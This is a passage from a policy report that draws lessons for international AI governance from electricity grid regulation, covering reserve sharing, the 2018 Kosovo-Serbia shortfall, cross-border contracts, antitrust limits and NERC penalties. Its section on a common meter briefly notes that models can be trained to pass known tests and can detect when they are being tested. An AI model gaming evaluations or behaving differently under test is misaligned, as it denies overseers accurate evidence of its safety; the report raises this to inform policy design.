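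The contract binds Swissgrid but not the power plants and local grids inside Switzerland. They follow a national Transmission Code, which the Swiss electricity industry maintains and counts as a guideline under the Electricity Supply Ordinance, according to Swissgrid's *Transmission Code 2019* (2019). Swissgrid (2020) said one of the main reasons for revising the previous version, from 2013, was the EU's network codes, which took effect between 2015 and 2017. Swiss companies thus waited at least three years for their code to catch up with the EU's.

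Switzerland has kept its formal independence but has less influence than a member state. Swissgrid takes part in decisions on amending the contract, but the regulation gives votes only to member states. The EU and Switzerland have also negotiated an electricity treaty meant to guarantee that they keep exchanging power during an energy crisis. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes the text.

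Albania's operator has signed the same contract as Swissgrid, but Albania has gone further than Switzerland by also accepting that an outside body may overrule its regulator. Albania belongs to the Energy Community, an organization that extends EU energy law to neighboring countries by treaty. A decision by Albania's regulator, ERE (2025), explains that under the 2017 regulation as it applies there, the Energy Community's regulatory board or ACER settles any proposal on which national regulators cannot agree.

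### What each technique costs

| | Speed | Uniformity | Sovereignty | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adoption (NERC) | Varies from days to years | One draft, with local changes and gaps | Each jurisdiction can refuse | Local law, where a regulator has set a date |
| Contract between operators (UCTE) | About four years from first draft rules to a binding contract | One text, with declared exceptions | Governments sign nothing | Only the parties can complain |
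| EU law extended by contract | Eight years from the EU's 2009 mandate to the rulebook, then 19 months to extend it | One text for operators, but not for companies outside the EU | Members can lose a vote, and outsiders have none | Regulators inside the EU, contract outside it |

The operators' contract was the quickest way to cover a whole continent because only the companies had to consent to it, but for the same reason no outsider could enforce it. Separate adoption protects sovereignty best, though Quebec's experience shows its drawback. EU law gives the most uniform result, but it depends on governments having already agreed, for much broader reasons, to accept majority votes and a common court.

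Europe used both contracts and law. The first contract gave the operators a common text and several years of practice with it while the law was still being prepared. A second contract then covered the countries where the law could not apply.

### Allied states

For countries that trust one another but will not accept a common legislature, the best approach seems to be for each to adopt the same text separately. Canada and the United States do this for grid reliability rules without a treaty on the subject. Allied governments currently mostly lack a common text for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the governments it covers deal with the same subjects in similar terms, but differ on almost everything else. Seventeen define which models or systems their rules cover. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of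 the model itself combined with a numerical threshold. The other fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a system produces. The same model could therefore fall under the rules in South Korea but not in a neighboring country, even if both governments worry about the same risk.

A body like NERC could give these governments one definition and one set of tests. It should not copy the Canadian timetable. Eight years is longer than chatbots have been in wide use, and a standard that late would describe models no longer in use. Governments could agree in advance that a new standard takes effect after, say, 90 days unless the national regulator publishes an objection. Each regulator could still refuse a standard, but could not block it through inaction. When the body reports on adoption in each country, it should count only standards that have an effective date there.

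Somebody would have to write the text. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea if governments and civil society take part. It cites the international standards on money laundering and bank capital as models. National regulators enforce the capital rules, and a country that ignores the money-laundering standards risks being blacklisted. Countries adopt both sets of standards separately, and both have worked among far more countries than NERC's standards cover.

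Thomas would exclude foreign companies from the American body entirely. He argues that they should not help write rules that American courts enforce, and says that excluding them is normal practice, including in other self-regulatory organizations. NERC is a clear exception, since Canadian utilities vote on standards that FERC then enforces against American companies. Their participation has helped make the same standards acceptable in Canada. Thomas is more convincing when he objects to letting a Chinese company test an American model's hacking abilities, but an allied company could help draft standards without seeing anything secret from the tests.

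### Accepting each other's approvals

Even with a common standard, a developer might have to prove compliance again in every country. If five developers sold their models in ten countries and each country ran its own tests, every new generation of models would need 50 rounds of testing. Under mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' approvals, it would need five.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that an American standards body verify developers' safety practices, and cites NERC as one precedent. Under reciprocity agreements, a model that passed would be "automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Google hopes this would let the American body set the global benchmark. The word "reciprocal" implies that the United States would accept foreign approvals too, but few other countries have frontier developers to test, so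 for most governments the agreement would mainly mean trusting American approvals.

Google's plan gives them little basis for that trust, at least at first. Until the body has settled on technical standards, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents and report confidentially to the American body. A regulator in Paris would therefore have to accept an approval based on a report it could not read, about whether a company had kept its own promises. Google says audits of the models themselves could follow later. Other countries would be wise to wait for those audits and insist on seeing the results.

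Mutual recognition also gives developers a reason to seek approval in the country with the easiest tests. An incorrect limit on a power line in one country can cause a blackout in the next, and a careless approval in one country would similarly affect the others, because they would have to accept it. Members would need a common minimum standard for testing and a way to check that each regulator met it.

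In 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) argued that national and regional rules would fall short without international coordination. The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), called for an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's oversight of AI met international standards and certify the countries that passed. National regulators would remain responsible for companies. Other countries could then ban imports from uncertified countries.

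Ontario's arrangement with its regional body is a small working example of the first half of this idea. Outsiders check the provincial operator, and the operator checks everyone else. A similar arrangement for AI would keep model weights and security details with the developer's own government, which matters when countries suspect one another of spying. It would also need few inspectors, because they would have perhaps a dozen national regulators to examine. They would still need to look closely at some of each regulator's cases to know whether its oversight was real.

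The trade ban is much less practical. *International Governance of Civilian AI* describes a ban on goods whose supply chains embody AI from an uncertified country. Companies now use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so the ban could cover almost anything. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a washing machine. A ban on only the models and the online services that run on them would put less pressure on uncertified countries but could work in practice. The International AI Organization does not exist, but countries that wanted mutual recognition could start with its proposed certification procedure, without the ban on goods.

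### What developers could sign

Some governments will neither adopt a common text nor accept another country's approvals. UCTE solved this by letting companies sign a contract with one another. Frontier AI developers could sign one with the same structure, which would oblige each of them to run the current tests, send the results to a common auditor and report serious incidents. The tests would go in an annex, so that engineers could replace an obsolete one without involving every company's lawyers.

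Addenda would also be useful here. If the annex required protection against theft by a foreign intelligence service, a developer that needed another 18 months to reach that level could sign now, declare the gap, and agree in the meantime to keep its most capable model off servers it did not control. UCTE let a committee of fellow members approve such declarations. That would be a mistake among AI developers, because rivals might refuse a reasonable request in order to slow a competitor, or excuse one another's gaps. The common auditor should decide, and should publish at least the deadline.

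Antitrust law limits what the contract could include. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this to a proposed scheme in which a developer would stop work on a model that failed a danger test, and its competitors would stop work on similar models. Letting each company decide for itself would carry little legal risk but would probably have little effect. A formal commitment could be automatically illegal. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

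A pause needs firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, and each of these would help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A safety motive might not protect them, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages it had caused.

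Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports and setting technical standards among the options. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Legal uncertainty still discourages cooperation that would probably be lawful. In December 2024, US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into the subject (Mercatus Center, 2026). Just Security reports that companies' lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies directly about security problems.

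Lawyers' caution is only part of the explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that these three rivals already share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors training models on their models' answers. Developers can evidently cooperate when it protects their revenue, but they would also have to accept costs under a safety contract.

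Grid operators did not compete with one another, but their safety rules still restricted trade. The N-1 criterion limits how much power traders can sell across a border. ERGEG therefore insisted that UCTE's handbook agree with the EU's rules for managing scarce cross-border capacity. An AI contract would need at least as much supervision, since its signatories would be direct competitors with an interest in keeping newcomers out.

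A law would largely remove the antitrust problem. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Until Congress acts, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. An American exemption would not resolve the problem in Europe, because the EU has its own prohibition on anticompetitive agreements, with its own exemption. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) found possible conflicts between EU competition law and cooperation on AI, and suggested ways to reduce them. These conflicts now matter in practice because, as Borak (2026) reported in September in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, leading developers want more coordination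 on the pace of development, the riskiest subject for them to agree on privately.

The contract could sensibly cover testing, reporting and security, while each country's law decided when a developer must stop. The contract would then be weakest when the danger was greatest, because a signatory in a country without such a law could carry on despite a terrible test result. But if the contract let the auditor warn the governments of the signatory's competitors, they might at least hear about the result.

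Grid operators had a reason to sign UCTE's contract because they needed one another's wires. AI developers don't depend on one another in this way, so they would need another reason to sign. Governments could provide one by placing a duty on companies in their own territory, as the EU did in dealing with Switzerland. For example, a cloud provider could be allowed to host a foreign developer's model only if the developer had signed the contract. The developer's government would not have to sign or ratify anything. The EU only required its operators to try to reach an agreement with their neighbors, but those neighbors already wanted to stay connected. Cloud providers would need a firm obligation, because they earn money from every customer they accept.

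This would work for a foreign developer that wants customers or computing power abroad. A Chinese company that trained on Chinese servers and sold only in China would have no commercial reason to sign. It might still agree to something narrower, such as a mutual promise that each company will warn the other if its AI agents break into the other's systems. This would reveal little about how either company builds its models and would not limit the output of either. Neither government would have to sign the agreement, though either could forbid its companies from taking part.

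## Dividing the burden and dealing with free-riders

A company can sign a common rule and still leave most of the work to the other signatories. On a shared grid, an operator that keeps too little backup power can rely on its neighbors' plants, and on most days no customer will notice. Continental Europe's operators guard against this by assigning each area a share of the reserve, calculating which area is short of power at any moment, and making that area return or pay for the energy it took.

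In early 2018 a power shortage in Kosovo and Serbia slowed clocks from Spain to Turkey. Grid operators knew how much energy was missing and where it had gone, but they could not get those responsible to replace it. The case suggests that better measurement alone will not make AI developers do their share of safety work.

### Shares of the reserve

When a power plant fails, the grid automatically draws on capacity that operators set aside in advance, called the frequency containment reserve, which takes full effect within about half a minute. Continental Europe has long kept 3,000 MW of this reserve, based on the worst combination of outages that operators expected (Continental Europe TSOs, 2024). EU law now also requires a probability test, under which the reserve should fall short no more than once in 20 years. To check this risk, operators simulate plant failures over at least 100 million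 minutes, or about 190 years.

Each operator's share depends on the size of its area, measured as the electricity generated there in a year plus the electricity consumed there. Because both count, a country that imports most of its power still contributes to the stability its customers enjoy.

Suppose the continent generates 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and consumes the same amount, for a total of 6,000. An area that generates 320 TWh and consumes 280 has 10 percent of the total and must provide 300 MW of reserve. An area that generates 20 TWh and consumes 40 has 1 percent and must provide 30 MW. If the smaller area had an isolated grid and its largest plant produced 600 MW, it would need 600 MW of backup, twenty times as much.

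The smaller area's operator gains a great deal from the arrangement, but it could gain slightly more by cheating. If reserve costs €10 per megawatt per hour, its 30 MW cost about €2.6 million a year. If it quietly stopped providing them, the common reserve would shrink by only 1 percent, to 2,970 MW. The operator would keep all the savings, while the extra risk would be spread across the continent. If every operator did the same, there would be no reserve.

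Operators also pool the slower reserves that take over after the first minutes by trading them on shared platforms. ENTSO-E's *Balancing Platforms* (2026) puts the economic surplus from these platforms at more than €1,185 million in 2025. About €301 million of that came from offsetting one area's excess power against another's shortage, so that neither had to adjust its plants. These savings are part of what an operator risks by breaking the rules.

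### Finding who is short of power

ENTSO-E's *ALFC report 2025* publishes every operator's reserve obligation for each month, but a published obligation does not prove that the plants will respond. Operators can see whether they did from the area control error:

ACE = ΔP + K × Δf

ΔP is the area's actual net export minus its planned net export, in megawatts. Δf is the actual frequency minus the target, which is normally 50 Hz. K is the response expected from the area, in megawatts per hertz of deviation. The full 3,000 MW must be in use when the frequency is 0.2 Hz off target, so the reserve gives the whole continent a K of 15,000 MW/Hz. The 10 percent area has a K of 1,500 and the 1 percent area a K of 150. Real K values are somewhat higher, because other equipment also reacts to the frequency.

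Suppose a 600 MW plant fails in the small area. The frequency drops by 600 ÷ 15,000, or 0.04 Hz. Plants in the large area add 60 MW, which flows out across its borders. Plants in the small area add 6 MW, so that area has to import the other 594 MW.

| | Large area (10%) | Small area (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP | +60 MW | −594 MW |
| K × Δf | −60 MW | −6 MW |
| Area control error | 0 | −600 MW |

The small area's error equals the lost plant's output, and its operator must start other plants or buy power until the error is back to zero. The large area's operator has done what it should, and that area has no error.

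The formula also shows when an operator fails to help. Suppose the large area has no reserve. The remaining areas can supply only 13,500 MW/Hz, so the same failure lowers the frequency by about 0.044 Hz. The large area should be exporting an extra 67 MW but is exporting nothing extra, so its error is −67 MW. The other operators can see that it is relying on their reserves, even though it did not cause the failure.

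ENTSO-E's rules make it difficult for an operator to hide a shortage by falsifying the inputs. The operators at the two ends of a cross-border line must use the same agreed measuring point, with a backup on larger lines. Across the continent, all planned exports and imports must add up to zero, and so must all measured flows, apart from small measuring errors. Two coordination centers check these sums, one run by Swissgrid and the other by the German operator Amprion. An operator also cannot reduce its K below the assigned value to make its duty look smaller, unless another area has taken over part of its reserve.

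No operator can always keep its error at zero, so ENTSO-E sets two limits for each area. Over a year, the average error in a quarter-hour may exceed the lower limit up to 30 percent of the time and the higher limit up to 5 percent. For the second half of 2026, the limits are 165 and 348 MW for the area that includes Germany, and 27 and 58 MW for Albania and Kosovo together. The limits rise with the square root of an area's share, so an area ten times larger gets only about three times the allowance. Random errors partly cancel out within a large area, so its operator can reasonably meet a stricter standard for its size. ENTSO-E's policy forbids operators from treating the limits as permission to keep less reserve.

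### Returning or paying for the energy

After an operator corrects its error, its area has still used energy that other areas produced. Operators call the difference between planned and actual deliveries unintended exchange. *New Settlement Procedure for Unintended Exchange in Continental Europe*, by Kleinekorte, Kasper and colleagues, explains that operators settled this difference in kind from 1958 until May 2021.

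ENTSO-E's *Policy on Accounting and Settlement* describes the last version of that system. Operators normally recorded each area's deviations from Monday to Sunday, and the debtor returned the energy over seven days starting on the following Thursday. If it had taken the energy during peak hours, it had to return it during peak hours, because power is worth more then. For example, if an area had taken 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) too much at peak times and the repayment week had 10 peak hours, its operator scheduled an extra export of 50 MW in each of those hours. The debtor owed the energy to the operators as a group, because nobody can tell whose plant produced it.

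The policy also specified what to do when neighboring operators reported different meter readings, so a dispute over one line could not delay the whole continent's accounts. If the readings were within 10 percent of each other, the coordination center used the average. If they were further apart, it used its own live measurements of the line. If it had none, it consulted both operators, and if they found no solution, it entered zero.

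Return in kind could be exploited because prices vary even within peak hours. An area could take power when it cost €150 per MWh and return it a week later when it cost €50. Serbia Energy, a trade website, reported industry complaints that some members were using the system to "play" with energy prices.

Since 1 June 2021, operators have paid for unintended exchange every 15 minutes. The base price is an average of day-ahead market prices across the continent. If the frequency is more than 0.02 Hz too low, each further thousandth of a hertz adds €2 per MWh, up to €160. If the frequency is too high, the price falls in the same way, which penalizes areas that feed in too much power.

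Suppose the average market price is €100 per MWh and the frequency is 0.06 Hz too low. The surcharge is €80, so the price is €180. An area that is short by 100 MW for a quarter of an hour has taken 25 MWh and pays €4,500, which goes to the areas that supplied the energy. Payments and receipts always add up to zero, so the system needs no central fund.

In October and December 2021, two areas, which Kleinekorte and colleagues do not name, ran up such large bills that the other operators examined what was going wrong there and pressed for improvement. The price had not prevented the shortages, but it gave the operators a figure to cite when they complained.

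### Serbia and Kosovo

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia does not recognize it. In early 2018 Kosovo's grid operator, KOSTT, still belonged to a larger control area with Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro. Serbia's operator, EMS, had to balance the whole area, although Serbia did not govern Kosovo.

In mid-January the area began taking more power from the continental grid than it had arranged to buy. On 6 March, ENTSO-E (2018) announced that 113 gigawatt-hours (GWh) were missing and that the frequency had averaged about 49.996 Hz since mid-January. Clocks that keep time by counting mains cycles, such as those on many ovens, were almost six minutes slow across the grid's 25 countries. ENTSO-E traced the shortage to Kosovo and Serbia and said that nothing similar had ever happened on the continental grid.

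Claire Camus, a spokesperson for ENTSO-E, explained the cause in ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute*. Members of Kosovo's Serb minority were not paying electricity bills to the Kosovo authorities. Other customers in Kosovo had covered the cost until the regulator ended that arrangement at the start of 2018. KOSTT said it could then no longer buy enough electricity for the Serb minority, so it took the difference from the continental grid. ENTSO-E faulted KOSTT for taking the power and EMS for not making up the shortage, as it was required to do.

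ENTSO-E's figures are consistent. A frequency of 49.996 Hz is 0.008 percent below 50 Hz, and a clock running 0.008 percent slow loses 346 seconds, or 5.8 minutes, over the 50 days (about 4.3 million seconds) from mid-January to 6 March.

Spread over 1,200 hours, 113 GWh is an average shortage of 94 MW. At 0.004 Hz below target, the common reserve alone would supply 15,000 MW/Hz × 0.004 Hz, or 60 MW, which comes to 72 GWh over the period. Other equipment could plausibly account for the remaining 41 GWh, since many motors draw less power when the frequency drops and some plants outside the reserve also respond. Each minute the clocks lost corresponded to about 19 GWh, so anyone with an oven clock could estimate the total shortage, but not who caused it.

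The shortage was small for a continental grid, averaging about 3 percent of the reserve, and it never threatened the supply in other countries, so emergency rules are little use against it. Under the current rules, the coordination centers identify the operators responsible when the frequency stays at least 0.05 Hz off target for 15 minutes, and they look for errors above 375 MW. Kosovo's average shortage was a quarter of that and moved the frequency by only about 0.004 Hz, at which the payment system would not have added a surcharge either. A small shortage that lasts for weeks can build up a large debt without triggering any of these mechanisms.

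In March, ENTSO-E was still asking who would compensate for the missing energy. In the end, all the continental operators did. ENTSO-E reported on 3 April that, once the shortage had stopped, they had together fed in more power than customers were using and kept the frequency at an average of 50.01 Hz. A clock gains about 17 seconds a day at that frequency, so recovering 346 seconds takes 20 days. The clocks were right again by the end of March.

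Joint repayment was a sensible way to fix the clocks. At an assumed price of €50 per MWh, the missing energy was worth about €5.7 million, or roughly one cent for each person on the grid. A long argument could easily have cost more. But under joint repayment, the operators at fault paid little more than anyone else, and the dispute over the unpaid bills continued.

The problem returned on 6 July, when the clocks fell a minute behind and automatically started another round of replacing the missing energy. Three days later, ENTSO-E said that the cause remained unsolved despite the EU's efforts, and that sanctions were possible, particularly against Serbia. A press summary by UNMIK, the United Nations mission in Kosovo, reported a warning that ENTSO-E could suspend Serbia unless it settled the dispute quickly. Camus suggested that letting Kosovo's operator take part in the continental grid in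 its own right might solve the problem, but disagreements between Belgrade and Pristina were delaying this.

The eventual arrangement removed Kosovo's grid from Serbia's responsibility. From 15 June 2021, ENTSO-E's limits on control errors grouped KOSTT with Albania's operator. The lower limit for the Albanian area rose that day from 26 to 36 MW, and the limit for the area led by Serbia fell from 74 to 69 MW. Some of the accounts took longer to settle. ENTSO-E's *Accounting and Financial Settlement of KF, ACE and Ramping Period (FSKAR)* (2022) still allowed returns in kind until the "issues with Kosovo and Ukraine" were solved.

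In 2018, ENTSO-E knew how much energy was missing and where, but nobody accepted the bill, so better meters would not have helped. The rules held EMS responsible for consumption in a territory where Serbia could neither collect payment nor cut off customers. The newer payment system would have billed the same company, which might still have refused to pay. The 2021 reform was more promising because it gave the responsibility to an operator that controlled that territory's grid.

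### Free-riding on AI safety

Free-riding in AI takes several forms, which need different remedies. The most direct is skimping on safety work, which is like a grid operator failing to provide its share of the reserve. Suppose thorough tests before a model's release would cost the developer $20 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. If only $5 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, it saves a net $15 million by skipping the tests, while everyone else bears an extra $95 million of expected harm. The developer also benefits from any trust its more careful competitors have earned for the industry.

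Developers and governments can also rely on other people's testing. A country without its own testing institute can read what the British one publishes and pay nothing. This does less harm than taking electricity, because a test method does not run out when more people use it. However, it can be hard to get anyone to fund the tests. If a set of tests costs $40 million and would be worth $10 million to each of ten countries, no country will pay for them alone, although together they would gain $60 million. Relying on others' tests becomes dangerous only when people wrongly treat a result for one model as evidence about another, or about the same model after further training.

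A developer can also move to a country with lax rules. Grid practice offers no guidance on this problem, since a TSO cannot move its power lines to another country. An AI company can register in one country, train its models in a second and sell them in a third. It needs years to build a large data center, but it can copy a finished model abroad in hours. Governments that want the investment may encourage such moves by keeping their rules weak. Rules that apply wherever a company sells its model, as the EU's do, remove much of the advantage of moving.

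### Candidates for a common meter

The area control error compares what an operator does with what it is required to do. An AI equivalent would need to set an agreed amount of safety work for each developer and have a way to measure how much each had done. Computation, shared evaluations and incident counts can each provide part of this.

Computation is the easiest thing for outsiders to check. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The total is about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company's bills provide a second reading, much like the meter at the other end of a cross-border line. If it owns the data center, there is no second party to provide one, and inspectors would have to estimate a rough upper limit from chip sales and electricity use.

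Even an exact figure for computation would not show whether a developer had been careful. Two companies could train equally large models, and one might test its model for three months while the other did no testing. Computation is a reasonable basis for dividing costs, as generation and consumption are on the grid, but it cannot take the place of the area control error.

Shared evaluations come closer to measuring what developers have done. An institute could run the same tests on every large model, with the same settings and effort. But developers can train a model to do well on a test they know, and some models can detect that they are being tested. A test that separates safe from unsafe models this year may be useless next year, whereas engineers have measured grid frequency the same way for a century.

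Test results also can't be cross-checked to catch cheating the way grid readings can. On the grid, exports and imports must add up to zero, so a false reading leaves a discrepancy in the totals. A developer can hide a bad test result without changing anyone else's figures.

Incident counts measure harm that has already happened, which is what the public cares about most. They also reward developers for not looking for incidents. Suppose one company has 500 million users and reports 50 serious incidents, while another has 5 million users and reports two. The second company's rate is four times higher, but it may just be more honest about its incidents. Counts are also a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe, since a company could report no serious incidents for five years and then cause a disaster in the sixth.

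A second list of incidents would make the counts more reliable. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, victims and outside researchers independently report 10, and four incidents appear on both lists. The developer has reported four of the 10 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 percent. If it reports the same proportion of all incidents, the true total is about 50. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. For AI, the estimate would probably be too low, because the best-known incidents are likely to appear on both lists and hidden ones are likely to appear on neither. Still, a regulator could use it to find developers that seem to report too few incidents.

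The Kosovo case suggests that someone must accept responsibility for each model before any of these measures is ready. When a model has several makers, as Alpaca did, each can say that a missing test was another's job, and even a perfect record would not settle the dispute. An agreement could make the company that runs a model for customers in a country responsible for testing it there, because that company can switch the model off. This would not cover people who download a model and run it themselves.

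Disputed territories could also complicate an AI agreement. Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement that counts chips by country would immediately run into that dispute. ENTSO-E's tables list operators and control areas rather than states, so Kosovo's grid could be listed separately even though several EU countries do not recognize Kosovo. An AI agreement could likewise list factories and data centers by company and site.

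### Paying for joint tests

A levy is the most natural way to deal with developers who rely on others' testing. Suppose a joint testing institute costs $200 million a year, and its members split half of the cost in proportion to training computation and half in proportion to sales in member countries. A developer with 30 percent of the computation and 10 percent of the sales pays 20 percent of the total, or $40 million. A small developer with 2 percent of each pays $4 million.

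Basing the levy on both sales and computation makes it harder to avoid. Under a levy on sales alone, a developer that gave away a very large model would pay nothing, and under one on computation alone, a company that earned a lot from a small but capable model would pay very little. Member governments could collect the part based on sales in their own territory, so moving the company's headquarters would not reduce it. The part based on computation would be harder to collect from a developer that trained in its own data center in a country outside the agreement.

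Developers might prefer to contribute staff or computing time, and some of that would be useful. But the grid's experience with returns in kind suggests that members would give what was cheapest for them. Idle chips with a list price of ten million dollars are worth less than that to an institute that needs biologists. An institute that depended on borrowed staff might also hesitate to criticize the companies that lent them. It would be better to require all contributions in money except access to the models, which money cannot replace.

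AI developers should not be able to pay the levy instead of doing safety work. A debtor on the grid can settle with money because a megawatt-hour from France does the same job as one from Poland, but testing one company's model does not make up for failing to test another's. Even grid operators limit how much an area can rely on outsiders. An area in continental Europe that buys reserve from another synchronous area must keep at least 30 percent of its own obligation at home. AI developers would likewise need a minimum duty to test and secure their own models, and the levy would pay for shared methods and second checks by the institute.

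Some developers will refuse to pay. If they have published their models, the institute could test those models at the members' common expense and argue about the bill later, much as ENTSO-E covered Kosovo's shortage in March 2018 before settling who would pay. Waiting for payment would leave everyone exposed to an untested model. The method would not work for a model that its developer keeps private, because the institute would have no access to it. The cost would also be harder to absorb in AI, where a single company might account for a fifth of all frontier models, whereas Kosovo's shortage averaged 3 percent of the reserve.

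A developer also has little reason to start paying for its tests if others already pay for them, and the July relapse shows how soon a problem can return when joint repayment doesn't fix its cause. The institute should therefore arrange in advance for someone else to be liable if a developer ignores its bill. Member governments could charge the cost to the cloud companies that offer the developer's model in their countries, and those companies could recover the money from the developer or stop offering the model.

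## Checking compliance and penalizing breaches

An operator can sign a common rule, pay its share of the costs and still break the rule, as E.ON Netz did in November 2006. North America tries to prevent such breaches with audits, fines and government supervision. Until 2019, continental Europe relied mainly on questionnaires, visits from other operators' engineers and the fear of embarrassment.

Both systems depend heavily on companies to report their own failings. AI regulators will have to do the same, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Self-reports have been good at revealing weaknesses on the grid, but outsiders have had to check them, and someone has had to have the power to act on them.

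### Audits and fines in North America

In the United States, NERC's six regional bodies check compliance under its supervision. Much of their information comes from companies reporting their own violations, which usually lowers the penalty. Regional staff also spot-check compliance with particular standards. At least once every three years, they audit the companies that balance the grid or operate its high-voltage lines.

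The regional body starts from two ratings when it sets a penalty. First and Faugust explain that every standard has a risk factor, which reflects the harm a violation could do, and a range of severity levels, which reflect how far a company fell short. Under NERC's original guidelines, the starting point was $1,000 to $3,000 for a slight breach of a low-risk requirement and $20,000 to $1 million for a severe breach of a high-risk one. The regional body then adjusts the figure for repeat offenses, cooperation and any attempt to hide the violation.

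FERC set the ceiling at $1 million per violation per day in 2006, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Canadian provinces set their own ceilings, including C$1 million a day in Alberta and C$500,000 in Quebec, so the same breach could cost about four times as much in New York as in Montreal.

Most cases end in a settlement. Of 1,025 violations that NERC published in one streamlined format between 2011 and 2020, only 44 did not. NERC files a notice of each penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless the company appeals or FERC decides to review it. Companies hardly ever contest a penalty, and FERC has re-examined the facts behind one from scratch just once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 fine. The lack of appeals may mean that companies find the penalties fair, or that paying is cheaper than hiring lawyers.

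### Sorting violations by risk

At first FERC wanted to know promptly about every violation. Some companies asked to report only those that materially affected reliability. FERC refused, because it thought that classing some violations as less significant would be subjective and send the wrong signal. The regional bodies therefore documented every violation with equal rigor. Even a minor violation with no fine needed a settlement agreement and a second document restating its terms, along with the original evidence, a repair plan and proof that the company had carried it out.

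Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the regional bodies could not keep up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC 564 older and mostly minor cases from 140 companies in a single filing. It proposed no fine for 541 of them. The fines for the other 23 totaled $91,000. That averaged $161 across all 564 cases, probably less than the paperwork for each had cost. FERC accepted the filing and warned that an excessive backlog could undermine the purpose of the law.

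NERC tried several shorter formats before it found one that lasted. Under "Find, Fix, Track and Report", which it introduced in September 2011, a company that had already corrected a minimal-risk violation could close the case with a brief spreadsheet entry. FERC later allowed the same treatment for some moderate-risk violations, and in 2015 accepted an even lighter category, the compliance exception, for minimal-risk cases that do not deserve a penalty. Companies with good internal controls can also log such cases themselves instead of reporting each one.

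FERC agreed to reduce paperwork but rejected changes that would have made compliance harder to monitor. In 2015 it refused to let NERC keep compliance exceptions out of public view, and in 2017 it refused again for exceptions that companies logged themselves. In 2022 it rejected a plan to replace monthly reports of these cases with periodic samples and to drop the minimum interval between audits of the most important operators. FERC had some reason for caution, since it had found in 2021 that NERC had not completed its audits of the regional bodies.

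Sorting gave staff more time for serious cases, but there is little evidence that it made the grid more reliable. The average age of a violation fell only from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013. FERC said in 2014 that the direct benefit to reliability was difficult to gauge.

A penalty from January 2019 shows why FERC was right to keep even minor violations on record. NERC proposed fining a group of companies $10 million for breaking its security standards 127 times. Individually, only 13 of the violations posed a serious risk, while 62 posed a moderate risk and 52 a minimal one. But NERC concluded that together they were a serious danger, because many had lasted a long time and they suggested that managers gave security too little attention. If the regional staff had discarded the minor cases, they might have missed the pattern.

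The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation. The maximum at the time was over $1.2 million per violation per day, so the companies could have owed more than $150 million even if each violation had lasted only one day. NERC also withheld their names to avoid directing attackers to them, which spared them much of the embarrassment. The penalty for a blackout can be higher. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, over a blackout that had cut off 3,650 MW of demand the year before.

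### Audits by other operators in Europe

UCTE studied the American plans for mandatory standards when it designed its own system after the blackouts of 2003, but did not copy the fines. Maas (2004), in *UCTE Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Process*, told European regulators that UCTE would issue notices of non-compliance and "no financial penalties". Fines might have achieved little, since governments owned many of the operators and most operators could recover their costs from customers.

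The Multilateral Agreement provided for two stronger remedies. De Francisci explained that if a breach caused no damage, UCTE's steering committee could put the operator on a "blackboard", a list of offenders, for up to a year. If it did cause damage, a panel of the International Chamber of Commerce, which arbitrates commercial disputes, would handle the claim. UCTE could also expel a member, but UCTE (2006) noted that it had never done so in 53 years and probably never would.

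In practice, operators filled in questionnaires rating their own compliance with a selection of rules. The 2006 questionnaire used a five-level scale from "guaranteed" to "severe non-compliant". UCTE concluded that compliance was the norm. Only one operator declared a severe breach, because its equipment measured frequency to within 0.25 hertz when the rule required 0.01 hertz. Demand in its area never exceeded about 1,500 MW, so UCTE did not consider the breach critical for the continent.

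The answers were not very reliable. Many operators sent them late, and some skipped mandatory questions without explanation. Eight operators gave themselves ratings that did not match the exceptions they had declared when they signed the contract. Some operators' comments also seemed to contradict their own ratings.

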